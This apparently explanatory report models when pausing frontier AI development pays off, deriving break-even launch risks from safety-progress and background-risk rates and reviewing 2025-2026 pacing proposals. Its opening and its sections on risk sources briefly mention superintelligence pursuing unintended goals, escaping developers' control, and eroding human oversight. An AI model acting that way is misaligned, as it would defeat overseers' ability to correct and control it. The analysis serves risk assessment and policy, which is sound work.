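# How the level of AI risk determines the value of pausing frontier AI development

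## What a pause gains and what it costs

A pause in frontier AI development is a deliberate stop or delay, for a stated time, in training AI models more capable than any that exist, or in fully deploying a finished system. People who call for one are mostly concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They worry that it might pursue goals its developers never intended and escape their control, at worst causing human extinction. Many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI advances at around 10 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. More modest proposals, which Gan summarises in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), would slow development enough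 to give safety researchers an extra year or two.

During a pause, people would go on dying of diseases that better technology might cure, and everyone would remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence might help prevent. Whether a pause is worth these harms depends on the probability of AI catastrophe, how much a pause would reduce it, and what else would go wrong in the meantime. A 10 percent chance of extinction sounds intolerable, and some people have argued that it would justify an indefinite moratorium, but a pause might remove only part of that risk.

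The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Every day without the operation carries a small chance of a fatal cardiac event, and the small chances accumulate. The operation carries a much larger chance of immediate death and then, if it succeeds, offers many more years in better health. Whether to wait depends on how dangerous the operation is today, how soon a more skilful surgeon might turn up, and how fast the disease is killing the patient. For AI, the decision turns on four quantities:

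- Launch risk, written p: the probability that launching superintelligence at a given date causes catastrophe. Launch is the moment at which the system goes into full use. There may be no single such moment, as Bostrom concedes, but treating it as one event makes the trade easier to see.
- The safety progress rate, r: how fast safety work lowers the launch risk.
- Background risk, b: the yearly chance of extinction, or of some equally permanent ruin, from causes other than the AI that is waiting for launch. It matters here because a successful launch might put an end to much of it.
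- Lives lost to slower progress: the people who die during the wait and whom an earlier, successful launch would have saved.

The benefit of a pause depends on both launch risk and the rate of safety progress, while its downside depends mostly on background risk and the lives lost.

Philosophers and economists have been modelling this trade-off for more than twenty years. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) weighed the speed of technological development against its safety. In July 2021, Binder published a minimal model of when to deploy superintelligence, which Bostrom lists among the forerunners of his own. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) examined when rapid AI progress should continue and when it should stop. Bostrom's timing paper followed in 2026, and in November of that year Gan considered a regulator who must write the rules before learning how productive safety research is.

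### Hazard and cumulative hazard

A phrase like "a 10 percent risk of catastrophe" is incomplete until someone attaches a period or an event to it. For dangers that run on over time, the basic measure is the hazard: the chance, in a given month or year, that catastrophe strikes a world which has escaped it so far. For a longer stretch, one simply adds together the hazards of successive months. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, or 1 percent, lasting a year. The twelve months sum to a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is slightly lower than that, about 11 percent, because the hazard in December threatens only a world that has survived until December. In general:

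probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

The constant e is about 2.718, and e^(−H) is the probability of getting through the period unharmed. If the hazard rises and falls, H is the area under its curve. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls this area cumulative risk.

In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, eighteen months of full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan's conversion also works from probability to hazard, and 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.386. Spread evenly over the eighteen months, that would be a hazard of 7.7 percent a month (own calculation). In Gan's model, however, the hazard rises with the AI's capability, so it would start below that average and end well above it.

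A cumulative hazard is not a probability, so it can exceed 1, as this one does. It is useful because it can be added across periods, unlike a probability. If each of two successive periods has a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, each has an H of 0.693. Together they have an H of 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe across both periods, not 100 percent.

This means that safety research reduces a high risk by a smaller proportion than a low one. Suppose safety work halves the hazard in every month. An 11 percent risk over a year would fall to about 6 percent, but a 75 percent risk over a given period would fall only to 50 percent. Reducing that 75 percent to 10 percent would require cutting the monthly hazard by a factor of about thirteen (own calculations). "Halving the danger" can therefore mean halving the monthly hazard or halving the total risk, and which one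 a speaker means matters more when the risk is high.

### Dangers of waiting and dangers of moving

The heart patient faces two dangers. Living with diseased arteries is a state hazard, which accumulates over time. The operation is a step hazard, which comes from making the change. With the same surgeon and the same patient, it is about as dangerous in June as in March. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the distinction familiar, although a few mentions are older, according to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*.

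AI development involves both state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from models already in use, which have more occasions to act against their developers' intentions the longer they stay in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much capability increases, not how quickly. According to Gan, a slowdown therefore adds state hazard without changing step hazard, because it spreads the same gains over more months. A full pause stops step hazard for as long as it lasts, but state hazard continues because existing models keep running.

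A pause lowers the risk of the transition to advanced AI only through the safety work done during it. Without that work, the pause only delays the transition and leaves the world exposed for longer to the risks of its current state, which accumulate over time.

In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that the growing literature on technology and existential risk treats stagnation as perfectly safe, which it isn't if dangerous technology already exists. This is a fair objection to some arguments for pausing, but its strength depends on how dangerous stagnation is.

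### Now or later, as opposed to ever or never

Whether to launch superintelligence at all and whether to launch it now or later are separate questions with different answers. Bostrom first compares launching immediately with never launching, and then considers when to launch, which is the question a pause raises.

The patient's case shows that whether a risk is worth taking depends on the alternative. Suppose the operation kills 20 percent of patients, and that without it this patient will certainly die within a year. An 80 percent chance of survival is then well worth taking if the alternative is never operating. Now suppose that a better surgeon, who loses only 10 percent of patients, arrives next month, and that the patient has a 3 percent chance of dying before then. Waiting gives a survival chance of 0.97 × 0.90, or about 87 percent (own calculation), which makes the 20 percent risk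 of operating now too high.

Even if superintelligence would be worth a 20 percent risk, it doesn't follow that anyone should launch it this year. If the risk is too high today, that is a reason to wait, but not enough reason to give up the technology for good. Never launching is a delay without end, so a risk low enough to make launching now better than launching at any later date must also be low enough to make it better than never launching. But a risk can be low enough to make launching better than never launching and still be high enough to make waiting better. A very high "acceptable risk" from a launch-or-never comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a pause of a year or two is worthwhile.

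### Whose losses count

How bad a delay is depends heavily on whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only people who already exist. Extinction is terrible on this view because it would cut their lives short, but so do cancer and old age, so a delay does serious harm if many of them die before it ends. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, and there could be so many of them that humanity's survival outweighs everything else. Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* that, because galaxies last for billions of years and any realistic delay lasts for years or decades, a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Someone with the person-affecting view can't use this argument and has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe.

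That balance tends to favour speed, but perhaps less than it first appears. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, argues that once existing people have a reasonable chance of living very long lives, they have far more to lose from a catastrophe and should become more careful about trading safety for speed. The promise of life extension is a reason both to hurry and to avoid botching the launch, and which reason weighs more depends on the numbers.

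### A year's pause in figures

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent and a year of safety work lowers it by a tenth (a continuous rate of r = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 per year). A one-year pause would then reduce the risk to 18 percent, a drop of 2 percentage points. A second year would remove a tenth of the remaining 18 percent, or 1.8 points, so each further year reduces the risk by a little less.

A pause removes more risk when the starting risk is higher. Equally good research removes only 0.2 percentage points in the first year if the launch risk is 2 percent, but 8 points if it is 80 percent. The loss from waiting a year is about the same in all three cases. If anything, it is slightly smaller when the launch is very dangerous, because there is less chance of a good outcome to delay. This is the main reason the value of a pause depends on the level of AI risk. The argument assumes that safety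 work removes a steady share of whatever risk there is, which could be wrong, for instance if a high risk is high because nobody knows how to reduce it. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

On the impersonal view, the main downside of a one-year pause is the chance that something else destroys humanity's prospects before launch. The risk from natural causes is tiny. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year, based on the long record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. No comparable record exists for war, engineered disease and other human-made dangers. To cancel a gain of 2 percentage points, these dangers would have to add up to a couple of percent, a high risk for a single year.

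Bostrom's 2014 book treated the dangers of waiting as small compared with those of the transition to AI. Kenzi Amodei disputes this in *Superintelligence 27*. Astronomers can detect some 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something must stop nearly all potential civilisations from getting that far. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI that expands through space, which would be as visible from a distance as a spreading civilisation. Other dangers would then deserve more weight. The argument is hard to dismiss but also hard to use. The obstacle may well lie in the past, perhaps in the origin of life. Other participants replied that the known risks do not look nearly deadly enough to be the obstacle, and that an AI could wipe out its makers without then colonising space.

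The harm from a pause is easier to see on the person-affecting view. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 62 million in a year, or a little under 1 percent of everyone alive (own calculation). That is less than the 2 percentage points the pause takes off a risk to everyone, which seems to favour the pause, but the comparison is too rough to rely on. An earlier launch would not have saved all of those 62 million, since even excellent treatments take time to reach people, so the figure overstates the deaths a pause would cause. But it leaves out the harm to survivors, who are a year older and spend the year with illness and poverty that the technology might have relieved. It also treats the loss of a few months of life the same as the loss of several centuries.

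The calculation also assumes that a one-year pause delays the launch by a year. The delay may be shorter if developers pause well before anyone can build superintelligence and chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause.

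## Describing the pause and what would happen without it

A "one-year pause" could stop companies from training new models or only from releasing them. It could bind one company or every country, and it could exempt safety research or stop that too. Estimating the value of any pause requires specifying these terms, its length, and the level of capability at which it applies. It also requires a forecast of what would happen without the pause, because only the risk that the pause removes counts as its benefit.

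### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the most sweeping version, a worldwide ban on work towards superintelligence. Under the institute's draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips to check compliance. People could keep using today's applications. The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until development could go ahead safely. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence is also open-ended. It had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety reported on it.

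In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a milder request. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say when those tools should be used. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later.

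They also did not say what pacing would involve. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as choosing how fast development proceeds, whereas a pause halts development and later resumes it. He adds that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. A slowdown that delays launch by a year can be valued with the same calculation as a full stop that delays it equally, except that developers keep taking risky steps in capability during the slowdown.

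The most specific menu is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, which has four options:

- A full pause. Companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which leaves none for training better models.
- Compute minimums. At least 70 percent of computing power would go to customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving 5 percent for improving capabilities.
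- A nine-month lag. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A risk cap. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

These are rules for American companies. The group's larger plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would slow development through an international agreement.

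Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants less than any of this. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democracies and their companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and suggested a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones.

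In early December 2026, the slowdowns under way were voluntary. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

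Researchers at the AI Futures Project have hardened their position since August, when they were divided over whether aggressive slowing should begin at once and regarded a well-run risk cap as the ideal. By 1 December, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) was recommending a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, his colleague Westover (2026) argues against relying on case-by-case risk assessments for now, because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe.

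### How the terms change the calculation

The length of a restriction can be very different from the delay it causes. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of Amodei's waiting period using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The estimated delay of 126 days is longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait recurs with each new model. But it is much shorter than all the waits combined, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

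The table lists several such estimates and how much each delay would reduce risk, if launch risk starts at 20 percent and safety work lowers it by a tenth each year.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Fall in a 20 percent launch risk (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | 2 points |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each new model | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.6 to 0.9 points |
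| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | 0.7 points |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | 0.2 points |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days | 0.01 to 0.02 points |

These estimates measure delay to different milestones. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates how long the compute cap would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement. Lifland estimates the effect of the pretraining delay and how long the 60 to 90-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The other two estimates, from Gould and Bostock, are of the delay to superintelligence. All of the estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

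If Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushed launch back by six weeks, it would be worth about 0.24 points, more than ten times the figure in the table. The table's figure is lower mainly because other research continues while pretraining waits, though Lifland also thinks his model understates the delay slightly. The delay may still be worthwhile because Anthropic wants the time mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, and extra effort on those could lower the risk even without a later launch.

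Which activities a pause stops matters as much as how long it lasts. A rule that only blocks the release of dangerous models leaves companies free to train them and use them internally. Westover points out that thieves could also steal the algorithms behind an unreleased model. Rules on training or research apply earlier in development, but they also slow work that would have turned out harmless.

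A capability threshold is one way to limit the delay. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes an "if-then" version of pacing. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move people and computing power to other work only if their research crossed the threshold. If the chance of research ever crossing it is 50 percent, the expected delay is half that of an unconditional pause. The conditional pause could still keep most of the benefit, provided the threshold separates dangerous research from safe research.

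How long a pause can last depends largely on who must comply. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted alone, so a domestic pause could last roughly that long. A pause under an international agreement might last years or even decades. A single company could pause only for a much shorter time. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a six-week pause would use up a substantial part of a company's lead.

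How a pause treats safety research may matter most, because without safety work a pause only delays the danger. The simplest kind of pause would make companies spend all their computing power on customers, leaving none for their own safety experiments. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research, but a regulator would struggle to distinguish it from capabilities research, since much research is both.

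To address this, the group's option with compute minimums would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used the allowance to improve its models would then pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies may keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant to their real systems. The group therefore suggests starting the minimum at about 5 percent of computing power and raising it to 25 percent once the arrangement works. Amodei's waiting period avoids the problem by restricting only research that aims to improve capabilities, although someone still has to decide which research that is.

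### The risk that a pause can change

The value of a pause is the difference between how the future would go with it and without it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from building AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, and so rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a set probability of disaster. This point holds even if he is too optimistic in thinking that the right choices can make the risk very small. A forecast of the future without a pause therefore has to include the precautions that companies and governments would take anyway, and the benefits of those precautions should not count toward the value of the pause.

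An overall estimate of AI risk also mixes dangers from different sources, and a given pause affects them differently:

- Models already in use. A halt to training leaves these running. A rule that sends all computing power to customers would even increase their use, and perhaps the danger from them.
- The next models that the paused developers would train. This is the danger that the pause can reduce directly, by giving researchers time to make those models safer.
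- Models built by rivals whom the pause does not bind. Their work goes on, and it may become more dangerous if they take the lead.

Suppose someone puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and attributes 3 percentage points to models already in use, 5 to rivals outside the agreement, and 12 to the next models of the developers who would pause. These numbers are invented, but any estimate has to be divided among sources in some such way. In this example, the pause can affect at most 12 points. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of that, the risk falls by 1.2 points, whereas applying the same tenth to the whole 20 percent would give a reduction of 2 points (own calculations).

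The 12 points of risk that the pause could affect would change with its terms. An international agreement that also bound the rivals would add their 5 points, making 17, and a year's work at the same rate would then remove 1.7 points. If the pause bound only one company, responsible for a third of the danger from the next models, it could affect 4 points, and a year's work would remove 0.4. The gains differ by a factor of about four, even though the overall risk estimate and the length of the pause are the same.

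The other 8 points belong on the cost side of the calculation. Danger from existing models and from rivals is background risk, which a pause prolongs if a safe superintelligence would have ended it. Someone who counts those 8 points as a benefit of pausing therefore claims a gain that does not exist and overlooks a cost.

This division is approximate, for two reasons. If a pause made the next models perfectly safe and the three hazards kept the same proportions throughout, the remaining risk would be about 8.5 percent (own calculation) rather than 8 percent, because some of the worlds that escaped one catastrophe would suffer another. The sources of risk also depend on each other. The AI Futures Project believes that much of China's progress comes from copying the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in America. If so, an American pause would also slow America's rivals,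 and part of their 5 points would be avoidable.

### Common mistakes

A pause should be compared with what would happen without it, not with a world that has no risk. Supporters get this wrong if they credit a year's pause with removing the full 20 percent risk, as do opponents who object that 18.8 percent would remain, as though the pause had created it. The same mistake can be made about a cap on risk. The AI Futures Project admits that its limit of 1 percent a month is enormous beside the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Its limit also applies to each company separately, so three companies at the limit would create a risk of about 30 percent in a year (own calculation). That is very high by any ordinary standard, but whether it is an improvement depends on the risk without the cap, which is 75 percent over eighteen months in the group's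 own example.

People also confuse lifetime risks with yearly ones. If someone expects a 20 percent chance of catastrophe over the next 40 years, spread evenly, the hazard is about 0.56 percent a year. Reading the estimate as 20 percent a year would overstate the yearly risk about 36-fold (own calculations). But spreading the risk evenly over the years is also wrong if most of it comes from launch, because a one-year pause then delays the launch by a year without removing a year's share of the danger.

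The hardest mistake to avoid is counting risks that a pause would only delay as risks it would prevent. IFP distinguishes two dangers of automating AI research. Automation could bring forward risks that would otherwise arise later, and it could reduce human oversight, which makes existing risks worse or creates new ones. Suppose that a future model could help someone design a dangerous virus. If a pause delays that model by a year and nobody uses the year to prepare, the world faces the same threat a year later. If governments use the time to build up vaccines and surveillance, only the resulting reduction in risk counts as a benefit of the pause. A loss of oversight is different because it may come from the speed of development itself. A slower pace could prevent some of that danger altogether if it gave human researchers time to check decisions they would otherwise have handed over to AI.

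## Finding the break-even risk when only extinction counts

The trade-off between launch risk and background risk is easiest to calculate on the impersonal view, where ordinary deaths during the wait don't count. The only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch. Binder's 2021 model shows how to do this and yields a break-even risk, p*, the launch risk at which a little more delay neither helps nor harms.

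### Deriving the break-even risk

Binder assumes that developers can build superintelligence whenever they choose. If the launch goes well, humanity is safe from then on and achieves its full potential. If it goes badly, humanity dies out.

Suppose the developers wait t years. With a constant background risk of b a year, humanity's chance of surviving the wait is e^(−bt). Meanwhile safety work lowers the launch risk from p0 to p0·e^(−rt). The overall chance of success, W, is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch then goes well:

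W(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))

As t grows, the first factor shrinks and the second rises. The derivative shows which effect is winning. With p for the launch risk at time t, it is:

dW/dt = e^(−bt) × [r·p − b·(1 − p)]

The term r·p is the launch risk that safety work removes per year. The term b·(1 − p) is what waiting costs per year. It is slightly less than b because a background catastrophe destroys a good future only if the launch would have gone well. Waiting helps as long as r·p is larger. Setting the two equal gives the break-even risk:

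p* = b / (b + r)

Developers should wait while the launch risk is above the break-even risk, p*, and launch once it is below. The gain and loss from waiting are equal at only one level of risk, because the gain shrinks and the loss grows as the launch risk falls. The starting risk, p0, affects how long developers should wait, but it is not in the formula for p*.

In Binder's example, safety work lowers the launch risk by 10 percent a year (r = 0.105) and background risk is 0.1 percent a year (b = 0.001). The break-even risk is then 0.001/0.106, or just under 1 percent. If background risk is 1 percent a year, the break-even risk rises to about 9 percent. Because only the ratio of b to r matters, slower safety work raises the break-even risk just as higher background risk does. If b is 0.1 percent and safety work removes only 1 percent of the launch risk each year, the break-even risk is also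 about 9 percent (own calculations).

Binder was surprised by how easily a gamble of a few percent could be rational for humanity. But the same numbers strongly support waiting at the risk levels people usually quote. At a launch risk of 20 percent, safety work initially lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points a year, while the loss from waiting is about 0.08 points (own calculation).

Even if safety work doesn't progress at a steady rate, the best time to launch is when the chance of a good launch is growing proportionally no faster than b. This gives a quick test that doesn't require estimating the launch risk. If another year's work would add more percentage points to the chance of a good launch than the year's background risk, waiting a year is better.

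A single threshold depends on the launch risk falling by a steady proportion each year, however. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by one percentage point a year. In that case the gain from waiting never shrinks, and with b at 0.1 percent, developers should wait the full 50 years until the work is finished. A foreseeable breakthrough can also justify a longer wait. Suppose the launch risk is 0.9 percent, just below the threshold for launching, and a discovery expected in five years would eliminate it. Waiting for the discovery would add about 0.5 percentage points of risk and remove 0.9, so the developers should wait (own calculations).

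Binder also treats all good outcomes as equally good and leaves out futures worse than extinction. The assumption that an attempt to build superintelligence always succeeds matters less, because a failed attempt that does little harm does not change the comparison.

### Actors who fear for their own survival

Most governments and companies care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A country faces a higher background risk than humanity does, because a nuclear war could destroy it without wiping out the human race. A government that expects superintelligence to protect it from that risk will therefore accept a more dangerous launch. If it puts its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year, it will accept a launch risk of up to 8.7 percent, while humanity should accept at most 0.94 percent (own calculations).

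Binder concludes from this that sharing a safety technique could increase the risk of extinction if it makes launching attractive to a frightened government while the risk is still too high for everyone else. For example, the government might prefer to wait when the launch risk is 12 percent, but launch once a newly published technique cuts it to 8 percent.

Whether publication is worse for humanity depends on what would have happened without it. At the usual rate of safety progress, the launch risk would have fallen to 8.7 percent in about three years, slightly above the 8 percent, and the government would have launched then (own calculation). Publication does harm only if those three years would have brought something better, such as a treaty or a launch by a more careful developer. That could well happen, but the worry is narrower than it first seems and hardly justifies keeping safety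 research secret in general.

### The break-even for a pause of fixed length

The threshold p* suits a decision-maker who can review the launch risk continually and stop waiting at any time. A law or treaty may instead fix the length of a pause in advance. The choice is then between launching now, with a success chance of 1 − p0, and launching after T years, with a success chance of e^(−bT) × (1 − p0·e^(−rT)). These are equal when:

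p0 = (1 − e^(−bT)) / (1 − e^(−(b+r)T))

A pause of T years is worthwhile if the launch risk today is higher than this break-even level. The table gives the level for several pause lengths, with r = 0.105 (own calculations).

| Length of pause | Break-even launch risk if b = 0.1 percent a year | Break-even launch risk if b = 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 percent | 9.1 percent |
| 5 years | 1.2 percent | 11.1 percent |
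| 10 years | 1.5 percent | 13.9 percent |
| 50 years | 4.9 percent | 39.5 percent |
| 100 years | 9.5 percent | 63.2 percent |

For very short pauses, the formula gives p*. Longer pauses are justified only at a higher starting risk, because safety work removes less risk each year while background risk continues at the same rate. With b at 0.1 percent and a launch risk of 1.3 percent, a five-year pause is worthwhile and a ten-year pause is not. For pauses of up to ten years, however, the break-even risk depends much less on the length of the pause than on b.

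### How large is background risk?

The best-known estimates are in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by AI at 1 in 10. These figures include permanent dystopia and unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists his estimates for the other causes as about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage.

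More than half of Ord's non-AI risk comes from two vaguer categories, "unforeseen" dangers of human origin (1 in 30) and "other" dangers (1 in 50). According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the "other" category includes dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. If all these risks are independent, the total non-AI risk is 8.7 percent a century, or about 0.09 percent a year (own calculation), which is close to the figure Binder used.

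Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If all of them were wrong in the same direction, p* could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.5 percent (own calculation). *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* considers a factor of three surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and forecasters disagree by far more than that.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 as 0.074 percent for nuclear war, 0.012 percent for disease and 0.0043 percent for natural causes such as asteroids. These add up to 0.09 percent, or about 0.0012 percent a year, which is nearly eighty times lower than the rate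 from Ord's figures (own calculations).

Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the tournament asked about a fall in the population to below 5,000 and did not count dystopias. But Ord and the superforecasters also disagree about the risks themselves, most of all about biology. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters'. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both superforecasters and experts thought biological threats were less likely to cause extinction than AI or nuclear weapons.

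The superforecasters also put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1 percent. Subtracting their 0.38 percent for AI leaves 0.62 percent, about seven times the sum of their estimates for the other causes they considered separately. They may have been allowing for dangers they weren't asked about, although medians from separate questions need not add up. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' median for all causes as 6 percent. The tournament's AI experts attributed 3 percent to AI, which leaves roughly 3 percent for everything else.

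An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a more recent figure from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. In March 2026, Metaculus users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The remaining 2 points, from other causes, come to 0.027 percent a year.

The table shows these estimates as yearly rates, with the break-even risk for each, again using r = 0.105. The conversions are this report's own calculations and spread each risk evenly over its period.

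| Estimate of risk from causes other than AI | Background risk per year | Break-even risk, p* |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, sum of the separate causes | 0.0012 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Superforecasters, all causes minus AI | 0.008 percent | 0.08 percent |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | 0.027 percent | 0.26 percent |
| Tournament experts, all causes minus AI | 0.04 percent | 0.4 percent |
| *The Precipice* | 0.09 percent | 0.9 percent |
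| *The Precipice*, three times higher | 0.27 percent | 2.5 percent |

The break-even risk varies about 250-fold across the table, but the highest value is only 2.5 percent. Someone who thinks the launch risk is 10 percent and that safety work removes a tenth of it each year should favour waiting on any of these estimates. The differences between the estimates matter to people who think the launch risk is around 1 percent or lower.

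Nobody can say yet which forecasters deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, examined the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that had known answers and found almost no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about long-term risk.

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, a blog article from June 2026, also gives a reason to think the higher estimates are far too high. Anyone who ranks many threats by estimated danger will tend to find the overestimated ones at the top. In the article's simulation, an evaluator examined 100 threats and was typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. The top-ranked threat typically seemed to have about a 1 in 100 chance of destroying humanity, when its true chance was about 1 in a million.

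The size of this effect depends on the assumed errors, as the author concedes, and the factor in the title is not a correction to apply to Ord's numbers. The direction of the bias is still plausible. Correcting for it would lower b, but it would also lower estimates of launch risk, since AI is the largest risk on Ord's list. If both fell by the same factor, the comparison between p and p* would hardly change.

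### Why the yearly rate may be higher or lower

The assumption that background risk is spread evenly over the century could be badly wrong. McAleese separates dangers that already exist, such as nuclear war and asteroids, from those that would arrive with new technologies. On Ord's figures, the existing dangers add up to only about 0.003 percent a year, and almost all the rest of the risk comes from technologies still to be developed. Background risk would then start low and rise as those technologies arrived. If governments slowed those technologies as well as AI, as McAleese recommends, b could stay near 0.003 percent and p* near 0.03 percent (own calculation).

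The yearly rate could instead be higher if forecasters expect a successful launch of superintelligence to end most other dangers. For a Metaculus user who expects that launch in 2040, the 2 percent risk from other causes falls almost entirely in the fourteen years before it. This raises the yearly rate from 0.027 percent to about 0.14 percent, and p* from 0.26 percent to about 1.3 percent (own calculations).

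The world has also changed since Ord made these estimates. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he judges that nuclear risk has gone up and existential risk from climate change has gone down. Vaccines now take far less time to develop, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI may help more people make biological weapons. The nuclear change barely affects the calculation, because even doubling Ord's nuclear estimate would add only 0.001 percentage points to b. Doubling the risk from engineered pandemics would raise b to about 0.13 percent and p* to about 1.2 percent (own calculations). If better AI would make biological weapons easier to build, pausing frontier development could limit that part of the background risk.

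None of these estimates includes the risk from AI systems outside the pause, which also belongs in b. If one country pauses alone and a rival has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, b is about 1.1 percent and p* rises to about 9 percent (own calculation). Rival AI can produce a high break-even risk much more easily than war, disease or asteroids can.

### Why a small reduction in risk does not justify an endless pause

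Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years seems to imply a much longer pause than these formulas do. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom first calculates that if ten billion people could live around each of the 10^13 stars in the local supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. On a utilitarian view, this seems to be an overwhelming reason to hurry.

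But a delay removes only the first part of a very long future, whereas extinction removes all of it. If that future would last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay loses 1 percent of its value, the same expected loss as a 1 percent chance of extinction (own reconstruction). The longer the future, the longer the delay that a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk can justify. The argument assumes that the value of all future lives can be added up and that later lives count as much as earlier ones, although Bostrom thinks weaker assumptions would be enough.

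Bostrom's figure counts only the value lost through starting late and assumes that humanity will survive the delay. It therefore doesn't justify pausing until the launch risk is practically zero, however long that takes. Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone at about 1 in 10,000 a century, and at that rate the chance of surviving ten million years is about 1 in 22,000 (own calculation).

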